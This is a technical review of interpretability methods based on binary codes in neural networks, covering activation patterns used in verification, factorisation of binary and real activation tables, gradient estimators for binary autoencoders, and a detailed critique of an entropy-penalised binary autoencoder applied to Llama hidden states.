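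For MNIST, Yerrapati and colleagues average the images that switch a neuron on, subtract the average of those that leave it off, and inspect the resulting picture. They also note which hidden neurons have positive or negative output weights for each digit. Both are reasonable ways to study a neuron, but neither needs the algebra. The researchers don't report the ideal of any digit, or how many test images satisfy one. So far, neural ideals have given readable rules only for very small codes.

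### The bits that most members share

A pattern forbids less if it leaves a bit free when members of the class disagree on it. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) defines a neural activation pattern as two separate sets of neurons, those that must be on and those that must be off. All other neurons can be either. Each rule in such a pattern concerns a single bit, so the pattern can't require that exactly one of two neurons be on.

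The pattern of a class is based on the share of its training examples for which each neuron is on. A neuron joins the "on" set if this share is at least δ, and the "off" set if it is at most 1 − δ. With δ = 1, the pattern contains only the neurons that are on for all the examples or off for all of them. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer inputs follow it.

The paper lists, for each digit, how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow the digit's pattern. Adding up the ten digits gives these totals:

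| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, only 78% of the images follow their pattern, rather than about 99%, because the algorithm checks each neuron separately and an image fails if it is an exception for even one neuron. Geng and colleagues call the method approximate for this reason.

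Such patterns are useful in verification, which means proving mathematically that a network behaves in a certain way. The usual approach is to take a training image and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's classification. These proofs cover few new images. In one of the paper's examples, changing each pixel of a training image of a 1 by at most 0.2 can make the network classify it as an 8, so a proof for that image can only cover smaller changes, and a test image of a 1 differs from it by much more.

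Geng and colleagues instead prove that the network answers 1 for every possible input that follows the pattern for 1. They use Marabou, a program that checks such statements by solving systems of linear constraints. Fixing a ReLU neuron as on or off makes it linear, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A verified pattern covered up to 84% of the test images, whereas neighbourhoods of training images covered none. They also check that no input can follow the patterns of two classes. This needs no computation if some neuron must be on for one class and off for the other.

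The proof guarantees only what the network will answer, and that answer may be wrong. In one example from the paper, a test image labelled 7 follows the verified pattern for 1, so the network is guaranteed to classify it as a 1. The image is ambiguous enough that the label may be wrong, but the proof would hold even if the label were right.

These patterns still contain many neurons that are unnecessary for the proof. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to remove as many of them as possible. Their basic algorithm removes one neuron at a time from the pattern and uses Marabou to check whether the statement still holds. If it doesn't, the neuron is put back. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, they looked at the region of inputs for which the network advises a weak left turn during a head-on encounter. Small boxes around three such inputs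 covered 4.23% of the region, the pattern mined from the whole region covered 26.36%, and the reduced pattern covered 32.43%.

The neurons that remain are candidates for the ones that matter to the decision, but the result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries to remove them. If either of two neurons would be enough for the proof, the algorithm drops whichever it tries to remove first. Verification is still impractical for VGG-19, a large image classifier, so the paper relies on much weaker evidence than a proof. It estimates the important neurons from adversarial examples and supports the choice with heat maps of the image.

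### Codes read from the weights

All the methods described so far need a table of activations. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) instead looks for binary patterns in the signs of a network's weights, without running any inputs through the network.

The hypothesis is that a network computes a feature on a whole group of neurons at once. For example, a single neuron can compute the feature "x₃ and x₆", where both inputs are bits, as ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If several neurons do this, each with positive weights for x₃ and x₆ and a negative bias, that group of neurons is the feature's code. In the weight matrix, which has a row for each neuron and a column for each input, the columns for x₃ and x₆ both have positive entries in that group's rows. Neurons can belong to several groups, as long as no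 two groups overlap too much.

Trained networks show this. A network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons learned to answer "true" if at least one of eight given pairs of inputs was on. For the pair x₃ and x₁₁, six hidden neurons had positive weights for both inputs and a positive weight to the output. Adler and colleagues could recover the pairs without knowing them by taking the absolute values of the first-layer weights and pairing each column with the column it correlated with most. This worked almost perfectly whenever the network had enough training data to learn the task well.

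The paper's most complete extraction uses a task that resembles a very simple form of vision. The input is a row of 128 bits, and the network must decide whether it contains four consecutive ones. Each input has six ones within a stretch of eight bits. The negative examples have three of four neighbouring bits set but no run of four. After training on 10,000 examples, a network with 128 hidden neurons was 99% accurate.

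A coding row for position i is a row of the first-layer weight matrix, and so a hidden neuron, that meets two conditions:

- its weight to the output is positive
- its four weights for the inputs i, i+1, i+2 and i+3 are all positive

The code for position i is the set of all its coding rows. Extracting the codes means sliding a window of four along every row and noting where all the signs are positive.

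In the paper's network, 70 neurons served as coding rows for at least one position, and each position had 12.8 of them on average. If the signs in those 70 rows were independent coin flips, a position would have only about 4. All the coding rows had a negative bias, which a neuron needs to compute "and". Two codes shared 2.35 neurons on average, about as many as two groups of about 13 neurons drawn at random from the 70 would share, though the paper describes this overlap as small.

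To test the codes, Adler and colleagues built a decoder that reports a run at position i if every neuron in the code for i is active enough. The required activation is the sum of the neuron's four weights, corrected for its bias, minus an allowance of 1.9 times the largest weight within an eight-bit window. The allowance is presumably there because the other two 1s in the input may fall on negative weights. They trained 50 networks and tested the decoder on 2,000 inputs per network.

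| Measure | Network | Decoder using the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a run when there is none | 0.71% | 6.82% |
| Misses a run | 1.65% | 7.66% |
| Finds the exact set of positions | Not part of its task | 82.63% |

The decoder makes about six times as many mistakes as the network. Some loss is expected because it ignores all neurons with a negative output weight, which the network uses as evidence against a run. The 82.63% figure also overstates how well the decoder locates runs, because it includes inputs without a run for which the decoder correctly reports nothing. About half of the inputs have no run, and the decoder finds the exact positions for about 72% of those that do.

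The definition of a coding row requires four consecutive positive weights because the researchers already know that the task is about four consecutive ones. The large number of coding rows is good evidence for their guess about what the network computes. But someone who didn't know the task would first have to notice the pattern by eye, or use something like the column-matching method, which was designed for pairs.

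Counting coding rows also suggests why a network stops learning when a task gets too large. Suppose it has ℓ inputs and j hidden neurons and must recognise k groups of four inputs. About half of the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of their input weights are positive, which gives jℓ/4 positive entries to work with. Each coding row for a group uses up four of them, so the average group can have about

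jℓ / (16k)

coding rows. With 32 inputs, 32 neurons and 32 groups, this gives 2, and the trained networks had almost exactly that number. For all three network sizes in the experiment, errors began to accumulate when the average fell below a value between 1.5 and 2. The agreement is impressive for such a simple estimate, though the experiment only shows that the two things happen together. It doesn't remove coding rows from a working network to see whether errors follow.

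In these networks every input has a known meaning, so the columns of the weight matrix are easy to interpret. A neuron inside a transformer reads the residual stream, whose individual coordinates may not mean anything. Adler and colleagues propose treating each deeper weight matrix as a product of two matrices, one that decodes the previous layer's features and one that writes them into new codes, but they have only preliminary results. They also say that sparse autoencoders work because they approximate the decoding matrix, so for a large network the approach may well need a separately trained model of this kind, which it was meant to avoid.

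### Factorising a table of bits

Boolean matrix factorisation can be used without classes or a guess about the task. It looks for a short list of binary patterns that would explain the table, such that every row is a combination of a few of them. A bit in the row is 1 if it is 1 in at least one of the chosen patterns.

*Binary Matrix Factorisation via Column Generation* (Kovács, Günlük and Hauser, 2020) gives an example with three patients and three symptoms. The patients' rows are 110, 111 and 011. Two patterns, 110 and 011, explain all three rows and can be read as two diseases. The first patient has one disease, the third has the other, and the second has both. For a neural network, the patients would be inputs, the symptoms would be neurons and the diseases would be features. Ordinary factorisation into real numbers handles this table worse. One common method makes the middle symptom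 look weaker in both diseases, because it adds their effects together, as if a patient with both would show the symptom twice as strongly.

A table's Boolean rank is the smallest number of patterns needed to reproduce it exactly. Computing it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large tables, and even finding the single pattern that fits best is hard. Most algorithms therefore use shortcuts that don't guarantee the best solution. Kovács and colleagues use integer programming, which can prove that a solution is the best one for smaller tables but takes too long to do so for larger ones. It still improved on the best known solution for 15 of 24 test problems.

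Patterns can be found in large tables if an approximate answer is acceptable. *Bayesian Boolean Matrix Factorisation* (Rukat, Holmes and colleagues, 2017) treats the patterns as unknowns and repeatedly proposes flipping single bits, accepting or rejecting each flip according to how well the result fits the data. The method also gives a probability for every bit. In images of calculator digits, it found the seven bars that make up the digits. The team also ran it on a table of 1.3 million mouse brain cells by 11,000 genes, which is about the size of a table of a million tokens by the neurons of a large MLP layer. With only two patterns, one pass took about five minutes on 24 processor cores, and 10 to 20 passes were enough. If the time grows in proportion to the number of patterns, as the paper reports, one pass with a thousand patterns would take about 42 hours.

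The "or" rule may suit neurons less well than genes. A gene is active if at least one process needs it, but a neuron adds up its inputs before the threshold. A feature with a negative effect can therefore switch a neuron off, and two features that each add 0.7 to a neuron with a threshold of 1.0 switch it on only when both are present. The "or" rule can't express either case, so Boolean factorisation would have to describe them with extra patterns that correspond to no feature.

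### Factorising the activations themselves

Both problems disappear if one looks for binary codes in the activations before thresholding them. Let D be a table of real activations, with m inputs as rows and n neurons as columns. The aim is to write it as

D = TA

where T is a table of bits with one column for each of r features, and A contains r real vectors, one per feature. This is the decoder from the toy example without the fixed bias vector.

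A column of T contains one bit for every input, so there are 2ᵐ possible columns, far too many to try. Slawski, Hein and Lutsik (2014), in *Matrix factorization with Binary Components*, show that it is enough to try 2ʳ, no matter how many inputs there are. In the version that fits activations, the algorithm goes like this:

1. Choose r inputs whose activation vectors are linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
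2. Write the activation vector of every other input as a weighted sum of these r vectors.
3. Guess a feature's bits for the r chosen inputs. The weights from step 2 then determine its value for all the other inputs.
4. Keep the guess if all these values are 0 or 1. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all 2ʳ guesses.
5. Pick r linearly independent columns from those that survive, and solve a system of linear equations to find the vectors in A.

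Step 3 works because the vectors in A are linearly independent. If one input's activations are the sum of two other inputs' activations, its bits must also be the sum of those inputs' bits.

For example, suppose two neurons give the activations (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4) for three inputs, and r is 2. The first two activation vectors are linearly independent, and the third is their sum. A feature's bit for the third input must therefore be the sum of its bits for the first two.

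| Guess for inputs 1 and 2 | Value for input 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | Keep |
| 0, 1 | 1 | Keep |
| 1, 1 | 2 | Reject |

The guess 0, 0 gives a feature that never occurs, so it is useless. The two remaining columns assign the inputs the codewords 10, 01 and 11, and the vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 3).

The running time grows linearly with the number of inputs but doubles with each added feature. Twenty features require about a million guesses. Slawski and colleagues note that the running time becomes significant at around 25 features if there are thousands of inputs. With a commercial solver that rules out many guesses at once, they handled 80 features on artificial data, but sparse autoencoders often have many thousands.

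Real activations are also never an exact sum of a few vectors. For noisy data, the algorithm first reduces the table to its r strongest directions, then rounds each candidate column to zeros and ones and keeps the r columns that needed the least rounding. On artificial data with 1,000 rows and ten features, it did almost as well as a method that was given the correct vectors, up to a noise level of 0.06. The paper also applies the algorithm to real DNA data. Each of 12 blood samples is a mixture of four cell types, and at each of 500 sites a cell type either carries a certain chemical mark or doesn't. The recovered bits matched those calculated from the known mixtures in 96% of cases.

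In *Learning Binary Latent Variable Models*, Jaffe, Weiss and colleagues (2018) object that this method builds its candidates from a small part of the data, so it gains little from additional samples and can fail when the data are very noisy. Their own method averages the products of two and of three measurements over the whole data set. They prove that its error shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows, whatever the noise level. However, it is slower. A model with 12 features took just under ten minutes on an ordinary computer, and in general the running time still grows exponentially. They tested the method on simulated data and on mixtures of human populations in genetics.

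Neither paper factorises the activations of a trained network. Besides the running time, an obstacle to doing so is that both methods need the r vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more features than neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, language models have more features than neurons. The two methods could therefore suit a small set of features in a wide layer, but not all the features that the hypothesis predicts.

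### When two codes fit equally well

Even with perfect data, the factorisation may have several answers. Suppose feature a, with vector u, never occurs without feature b, with vector v. For example, a could stand for "poodle" and b for "dog". The activations are then au + bv, and a little rearranging gives

au + bv = a(u + v) + (b − a)v

Since a is never 1 when b is 0, b − a is always 0 or 1, so it is also a bit, meaning "dog, but not a poodle". Both codes reconstruct every activation vector exactly, and both are easy to interpret. The first represents a poodle as a dog with something added, while the second represents poodles and other dogs as separate things, each with its own vector.

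The algorithm of Slawski and colleagues runs into this problem. Suppose u and v are still (2, 1) and (1, 3), but the three inputs are another dog, a poodle and a tram, with activations (1, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 0). Every feature must then be 0 for the tram, and there is no longer any reason to reject the guess 1, 1. The columns "poodle", "dog" and "dog, but not a poodle" all remain, though only two are needed. Any two of them give an exact factorisation. The pair "dog" and "dog, but not a poodle" has the vectors (3, 4) and (−2, −1), so it represents other dogs as poodles with something taken away.

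A researcher who prefers few active bits would choose "poodle" and "dog, but not a poodle", because each animal then has one active bit. But that preference is not evidence that the network separates the two in the same way.

Features that never occur together cause the same trouble. If a and b exclude each other, a + b is also a bit, and

au + bv = (a + b)v + a(u − v)

Jaffe and colleagues state a condition that rules out both cases. They call a code rigid if the only weighted sums of its bits that always equal 0 or 1 are the single bits themselves. If the code is rigid and the vectors are linearly independent, the factorisation is unique except for the order of the features. A code is always rigid if every feature occurs alone in some input and every pair of features occurs without any others in some input. This is because the single-feature inputs mean that every weight in the sum must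 be 0 or 1, and the two-feature inputs mean that at most one of any two weights can be 1.

In their main version of the problem, Slawski and colleagues require the r vectors to add up to 1 for every neuron. They can then assume less, needing only that each feature occurs alone at least once. The sum constraint makes sense for the proportions in a blood sample, but there is no reason for activations to satisfy it.

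They also show that their main version very likely has a unique answer if the bits are independent coin flips and there are many more inputs than features. With 100 inputs and 10 features, the main term in their bound on the chance of failure is below one in a billion. However, the features that researchers hope to find in language models don't fit the coin-flip assumption, because most are rare and many imply or exclude one another, as "poodle" implies "dog" and "Monday" excludes "Tuesday".

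A fixed bias vector adds one more ambiguity. If the decoder adds a vector c to every reconstruction, then

c + au = (c + u) + (1 − a)(−u)

so one can flip any bit by reversing its vector and adjusting the bias. With r features, this gives 2ʳ codes that all fit equally well. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that a feature that is always on could play the part of the bias. But such a feature breaks their own condition, because 1 − a is then a weighted sum of two bits that is always 0 or 1.

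Flipping is mostly harmless, because "poodle" and "not a poodle" contain the same information. We can choose between them with a convention, such as requiring each bit to be on for at most half of the inputs. But we can't settle by convention whether the network represents a poodle as a special kind of dog or as something separate. An autoencoder with a binary code has the same decoder equation, so it has these ambiguities too. Two training runs may give different codes that both reconstruct the data correctly, which matters when stability across runs is used as a test.

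## How is an autoencoder trained to produce binary codes?

The factorisation algorithms that are guaranteed to succeed can't handle the thousands of features that researchers expect to find in a language model. An autoencoder has no such guarantee and learns its code by gradient descent. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector by a matrix, which is easy to train, and then compares each entry of the result with a threshold, which is hard to train.

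### Why a threshold blocks gradient descent

Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. To find that direction, it multiplies the slopes of all the operations between the weight and the error. In a binary encoder, one of these operations is the step function, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum (the pre-activation) is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. This function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so its slope is zero for practically every input. That makes the whole product zero, and the encoder's weights never change. The decoder can still learn because its weights come after the step function.

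Suppose an encoder has a single weight and its input is always 1, so the pre-activation a equals the weight. The decoder multiplies the bit by 2, and the number to reconstruct is 0.5. At a = 0.3 the bit is on, so the reconstruction is 2 and the squared error is 2.25. Switching the bit off would lower the error to 0.25. The slope of the error with respect to the bit is 2 × (2 − 0.5) × 2 = 6, which is positive, so lowering the bit is the right direction. But a small change in a doesn't change the bit, so the slope with respect to a is 6 × 0 = 0 and gradient descent leaves the weight where it is.

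A surrogate gradient, also known as a straight-through estimator, gets round this. Training still uses the step function to compute the output, but replaces its slope with a made-up one when computing the update. A common choice is the slope of the sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(a)(1 − σ(a))

This is 0.25 at the threshold, 0.24 at a pre-activation of 0.3 and 0.007 at 5. In the example, the slope with respect to a becomes about 1.47. With a learning rate of 0.1, three updates take the weight from 0.3 to 0.15, then to just above zero, then to −0.15, which switches the bit off.

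The weight doesn't stay there. With the bit off, the reconstruction is 0, which is too low, so the next three updates each raise the weight by about 0.05, and the bit switches on again. The update after that switches it off. This cycle repeats, so the bit is on in one step out of four. A real-valued code would settle at 0.25 and reconstruct the target exactly, while the bit only averages 0.25. In a full autoencoder the decoder would adapt too, here by moving its weight towards 0.5. But a bit near its threshold can keep switching if different inputs need different amounts of the same vector.

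Units far from the threshold have the opposite problem, because their updates are too small. At a = 5, an update is 37 times smaller than at a = 0.3, so a unit whose pre-activations are all around 5, or all around −5, barely learns and stays on or off for every input. Large encoder weights make this more likely. If the threshold is zero and the encoder has no bias, doubling its weights leaves every codeword unchanged but moves every pre-activation twice as far from the threshold.

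A surrogate gradient points in a useful direction often enough to train many networks. But it is not the true gradient of the error, and training with it can fail, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' lookup-table experiments.

### Sampling the bits

The other main estimator, Gumbel-Softmax, makes the bits random during training. In general, it chooses among several options by adding random noise to each option's score. For a single bit, it draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the noise g = ln(u/(1 − u)), and sets the bit to 1 if a + g is positive. The probability of a 1 is then σ(a), which is 57% at a = 0.3.

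The sampled bit still comes from a step function, so training replaces it with a smooth version:

y = σ((a + g)/τ)

The number τ is the temperature. At a high temperature, y varies smoothly between 0 and 1, and at a low one it is almost always close to 0 or 1. For example, if a = 0.3 and u = 0.4, then a + g = −0.105, and y is 0.47 at a temperature of 1, 0.26 at 0.1 and 0.00003 at 0.01. The slope of y with respect to a at these three temperatures is 0.25, 1.9 and 0.003.

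At high temperatures, the decoder learns to use intermediate values that it won't receive once the code is binary. At low temperatures, most slopes are nearly zero, but a draw that lands close to the threshold can have a slope of up to 0.25/τ, or 25 at a temperature τ of 0.01, so the updates are erratic. One can start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, or pass the sampled bit to the decoder and use the smooth version only to compute the slope.

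The two estimators are closely related. As the temperature approaches zero, the slope of y, averaged over the noise, approaches σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), because this is the slope of the probability that the bit is 1. The sigmoid surrogate is therefore the average slope of a noisy threshold. Sampling doesn't give units far from the threshold larger updates on average. But at a = 5 the noise switches the bit off in 0.7% of draws, so training occasionally computes the error with the bit off, whereas a fixed threshold would always keep it on.

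### The entropy-trained binary autoencoder

Cho and colleagues use the sigmoid surrogate in a binary autoencoder for the hidden states of language models. They aim to avoid two common faults of sparse autoencoders: dense features, which are active on a large share of inputs, and dead features, which are almost never active. Sparse autoencoders usually penalise activity on each input separately. Cho and colleagues instead penalise the entropy of the code over a batch of inputs.

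In the notation used earlier for sparse autoencoders, the model computes

c = step(Ex)

x̂ = Dc + b

where c is the binary code. The step function replaces ReLU, and the encoder has no bias vector. All its boundaries therefore pass through the origin, so x and 2x always get the same codeword. This contradicts one of the paper's suggestions, that the binary code can separate features with the same direction but different distances from the origin. An encoder without a bias can't do that.

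Training minimises the sum of three quantities, computed on batches of 512 hidden states:

- the average length of x − x̂
- α_e times the sum of the entropies of the individual bits
- α_c times the sum of the absolute covariances between all pairs of different bits

The entropy of a bit depends on p, the fraction of examples in the batch for which the bit is on. The covariance of two bits is the fraction of examples for which both are on, minus the product of their values of p. It is zero if the bits are uncorrelated.

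By default, the code has four times as many bits as the hidden state has entries, and both weights, α_e and α_c, are 10⁻⁷. Training uses the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0005 and runs for 2,000 passes over the data, with α_e at zero for the first 500. These small weights still matter because the entropy can reach hundreds of bits, while the reconstruction loss is around 0.001 to 0.01 late in training. At 600 bits, the entropy term is 0.00006, or about 1% of a reconstruction loss of 0.006.

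### A missing term in the entropy formula

Cho and colleagues print the entropy of the code as

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This formula omits the second term of a bit's entropy, −(1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). A bit that is on half of the time therefore contributes 0.5 instead of 1, and r such independent bits add up to r/2 instead of r. According to the appendix, the reported entropies come from this formula. *二値化スパースオートエンコーダ* (趙, 楊 and colleagues, 2026), a short Japanese account of the same work, repeats it.

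The results suggest that the program used the complete formula, because the estimates match r in a test with r fair bits. The short formula could give the same result if the autoencoder stored every feature in two identical bits, but the covariance penalty penalizes such copies. Only the code could confirm which formula was used, and the paper doesn't link to it.

The complete formula gives a bit and its opposite the same penalty, so "poodle" and "not a poodle" are penalized equally. With the short formula, the penalty is 0.33 for a bit that is on for 10% of the inputs and 0.14 for one that is on for 90%, so flipping the bit for a rare feature would reduce the penalty. The short formula's penalty is highest for a bit that is on 37% of the time, so training would also push a bit that is on half of the time towards being always on.

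### Which codes have a low penalty?

The covariance penalty is meant to keep the sum of the bits' entropies close to the entropy of the whole code. In the toy layer, dependence between the bits made that sum too high.

However, bits can be uncorrelated in pairs and still depend on one another. For example, suppose a and b are independent fair bits, and c is 1 only when exactly one of a and b is 1. Each pair is uncorrelated, but a and b together determine c.

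| a | b | c = a XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each bit is on in half of the rows. Any two of them are both on in one row out of four, as they would be if they were independent, so all covariances are zero. The three entropies add up to 3 bits, but the true entropy is 2 bits because any two of the bits determine the third. The gap can be much larger. Ten independent fair bits have 1,023 combinations of this type, counting the ten bits themselves, and every pair is uncorrelated. Their entropies add up to 1,023 bits, but the true entropy is 10 bits. The sum is therefore only an upper bound on the entropy of the code, even when the covariance penalty is zero.

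These penalties also do not obviously produce a sparse code. Suppose there are 16 equally likely inputs. If each input has its own bit, exactly one bit is on at a time, and each bit has an entropy of 0.34, which adds up to 5.4 bits. If the inputs are instead numbered with four fair bits, two are on at a time on average, their entropies add up to only 4 bits, and they have no covariance. Both penalties are therefore lower for the dense code, even though none of its bits has a simple meaning. If training produces one bit per input, the reason must be the reconstruction loss, because four decoder vectors can rebuild the 16 hidden states only if those states happen to be sums of the vectors. A binary sparse coder instead limits the number of active bits directly.

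The entropy penalty settles one ambiguity in factorisation. The bits "poodle" and "dog" can describe the same activations as "poodle" and "dog, but not a poodle", and the penalty favours the pair with the lower total entropy. If 10% of the inputs are poodles and another 10% are other dogs, the first pair has a total entropy of 1.19 and the second has 0.94. If 80% are other dogs, the totals are reversed. The choice therefore depends on how often each kind of dog occurs in the data, which may have nothing to do with how the network represents dogs.

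The covariance penalty also discourages bits from varying, even when they are independent, because independent bits show small covariances by chance in a batch of 512. For two fair bits, the average size is about 0.009. A code of 8,192 fair bits has 67 million ordered pairs, so these chance covariances would add up to roughly 590,000. With the default weight, the resulting penalty would be 0.06, which is more than the typical reconstruction loss.

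### Recovering a known entropy

To check the entropy estimates, Cho and colleagues created artificial vectors with 2,048 entries. They chose r directions at right angles to one another, then built each vector by flipping a fair coin for every direction and adding up the directions that came up heads. The true entropy is therefore r bits. They tested values of r from 0 to 512, with 65,536 vectors for each value, and codes of various widths. The estimates matched r closely at every width, but were clearly higher without the two penalties.

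In the training curves for r = 2, the reconstruction loss and the entropy both decrease steadily when the penalties are used. Without them, the loss drops quickly while the entropy stays fairly high. Later the entropy suddenly falls to nearly zero, and both fluctuate at the end. Cho and colleagues conclude that gradient descent tends to find low-entropy codes by itself and that the penalties make the process more stable.

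The test is a good check of the implementation, but the data fit the method perfectly because each vector is an exact sum of independent binary features, which the decoder can represent. The entropy estimate also relies on this independence. For r = 512, the estimate is 512 bits, although 16 bits are enough to number all 65,536 vectors in the sample. 512 bits is the correct entropy of the process that generated the data, but the calculation assumes that all combinations of bits can occur, and the sample is much too small to confirm that.

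A second test used Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model. Cho and colleagues fed it random sequences of r tokens, with two possible values for each token, and collected the hidden states from layer 12. The entropy of these states can't be higher than r but may be lower, since a hidden state need not preserve the whole sequence. The estimates were consistent with that limit. Cho and colleagues treat this test as a supplement to the main one because nobody knows the hidden states' true entropy.

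On real hidden states, undetected dependence between bits can make the estimate too high, and anything the code fails to capture can make it too low.

### Entropy inside a language model

Cho and colleagues then used the estimate to study how information builds up in Llama 3.2-1B. They sampled 262,144 texts from the Pile, a large text collection, and recorded the hidden states of the 1st, 2nd, 4th and so on up to the 1,024th token. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of layer and position.

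The estimated entropy rose with position and then levelled off. In deeper layers it was higher and levelled off at later positions, remaining below about 700 bits. Cho and colleagues infer that each layer has a limited bandwidth and discards or distorts any information that exceeds it. In their view, every layer has its own implicit context window, which is wider in deeper layers.

The pattern fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't trace any information to a particular token. Entropy measures how much the hidden states vary across texts. It can level off because the model drops older tokens, or because it keeps a summary that doesn't become more varied as the text gets longer. One could distinguish these cases by changing an early token and measuring how much the later codewords change.

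Comparing layers is also difficult because the result depends on the scale of the hidden states. Doubling the length of every hidden state preserves the information but doubles the reconstruction loss, while the penalties stay the same, so training favors using more bits. Vectors in the residual stream usually get longer from layer to layer, so part of the increase with depth could come from their length. Scaling the hidden states of every layer to the same average length before training would remove this effect.

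Cho and colleagues also studied in-context learning, in which a prompt contains solved examples of a task before the question. The task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They used prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 examples and recorded the hidden state of the last token, a colon after the word "sentiment". The estimated entropy fell as they added examples, even though the prompts became longer.

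Cho and colleagues interpret this as evidence that in-context learning works by removing information irrelevant to the task, rather than by learning something new from the examples. A less surprising explanation is that the examples narrow down the next word. Many words could follow the colon when there are no examples, but after eight examples the answer is clearly "positive" or "negative", so the hidden states used to predict the next word become more alike. This would happen whether the model learned the task from the examples or recognised one it already knew.

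### Burstiness

To interpret a feature, researchers look at the inputs on which it is most active. A bit has no strength, so Cho and colleagues use a substitute called burstiness, which compares the bit with its average:

β = log₂ |c − p|

Here c is the bit's value for this input and p is the share of all inputs for which the bit is on. The result is highest when the bit is furthest from its average. 趙 and colleagues illustrate this with four bits whose averages are 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. For an input with the codeword 1101, the differences are 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, so the first bit is the most bursty, followed by the third.

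Sorting the bits by burstiness is the same as sorting them by information. In information theory, observing a value with probability q provides −log₂ q bits of information. Here q equals 1 − |c − p|, so a burstier bit provides more information. The four bits in the example provide 3.3, 0.15, 1.7 and 0.7 bits of information.

For each token, Cho and colleagues count the ten most bursty features as active. A feature can therefore count as active because something is missing, as with the third bit in the example, which ranks second although it is off. Rare features also outrank common ones. A bit that is on for half of the inputs never differs from its average by more than 0.5, so it gets into the top ten only if fewer than ten other bits differ more from theirs. Dense bits can therefore exist in the code without showing up as dense features.

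### Feature counts and scores

Cho and colleagues compared their autoencoder with five alternatives: a ReLU sparse autoencoder, the same model with its activations rescaled, a Top-k autoencoder with k = 15, a "gated" ReLU model that sets activations below 0.5 to zero, and a transcoder. They trained the models on about 6.6 million hidden states from the Pile and tested them on novels from BookCorpus.

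A procedure called ComSem scores the features. A language model, GPT-4.1 or its smaller version, reads five tokens on which a feature was active, along with their sentences, and describes what the tokens have in common. It then judges whether the description fits each of up to eight more tokens from the same feature, and the score is the share that fit. This avoids asking the model to predict activation strengths as numbers, which language models do less reliably. For example, a feature described as "body part nouns" scored 1.0.

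The paper's abstract claims that the binary autoencoder produces the largest number of interpretable features. The table compares it with the Top-k autoencoder, using the scores from GPT-4.1. The first four rows are from Llama 3.2-1B and the last is from Llama 3.2-3B.

| Layer | Active features, Top-k | Active features, binary | Mean score, Top-k | Mean score, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,531 | 3,012 | 0.445 | 0.439 |
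| 9 | 3,179 | 4,675 | 0.461 | 0.394 |
| 11 | 3,417 | 5,464 | 0.452 | 0.382 |
| 14 | 2,702 | 6,120 | 0.418 | 0.323 |
| 20 (3B) | 3,234 | 9,308 | 0.425 | 0.348 |

The claim fails at layer 5, where the Top-k model has more active features and more features with a score above zero (2,763 against 2,449). In the other four settings, the binary autoencoder has the most of both. The Top-k model has the higher mean score in all five. Multiplying the number of active features by the mean score gives a total that reflects both quantity and quality. The Top-k model has the higher total at layer 5 (1,571 to 1,322), and the binary autoencoder has the higher total in the other settings, by more than two to one in the 3B model.

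The binary autoencoder also has dead features. In its 8,192-bit code for the 1B model, more than 5,000 bits at layer 5 were active too rarely to count.

The number of active features depends heavily on the selection method. Every token contributes exactly ten features, so a method gets a high count if it spreads its selections evenly across features. Burstiness helps spread them because it adjusts for how often each bit is on. The ordinary baselines select by raw strength, so a few features with large values can account for most of the selections. Rescaling the ReLU autoencoder, without retraining it, raised its count at layer 9 from 1,914 to 3,161 but lowered it at layer 5 from 1,922 to 567. Because rescaling alone can change the count this much, it is hard to attribute the binary model's lead to its training.

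Some baselines also seem poorly tuned. The gated model had 17 active features at layer 5 and 2,948 at layer 14, perhaps because the norms of hidden states in early layers are too small for many activations to exceed 0.5. A comparison with baselines tuned separately for each layer would be more convincing.

### Are the low-scoring features hard to describe?

Cho and colleagues attribute the lower mean scores to their model also finding complex or vague features that are hard to describe. Some examples support this. One feature was active on the fragment "em" in words such as "trembled", and GPT-4.1 described it as trembling or shaking. The feature scored 0, although the spelling pattern is real. The instructions also forbid descriptions such as "subword token", which would have suited some features.

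Other low-scoring features were active on function words like "only" or "was", often several times in the same sentence. These features could represent something about the context, as Cho and colleagues suggest, or they could be noise. In their two-dimensional map, the hidden states for three high-scoring features form clear clusters, while those for three low-scoring features are scattered. They take this as a sign that the low-scoring features are deeply hidden and need a more powerful method to extract, though meaningless features would also look scattered.

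The paper also shows that the binary autoencoder gets the highest mean score once its low-scoring features are removed. It doesn't remove the low-scoring features of the baselines, however. The published totals are enough to calculate what happens if one drops the features of the Top-k model that scored zero:

| Layer | Binary, best features only | Top-k, features above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3,500 features, mean 0.574 | 2,684 features, mean 0.575 |
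| 14 | 3,970 features, mean 0.496 | 2,004 features, mean 0.564 |
| 20 (3B) | 5,700 features, mean 0.544 | 2,508 features, mean 0.548 |

The advantage in quality disappears, but in two of the three settings the binary autoencoder still yields many more features at nearly the same mean score. This is a better argument for the method than the paper's own comparison. Both columns are somewhat inflated because the same answers are used to select the features and to compute their mean score.

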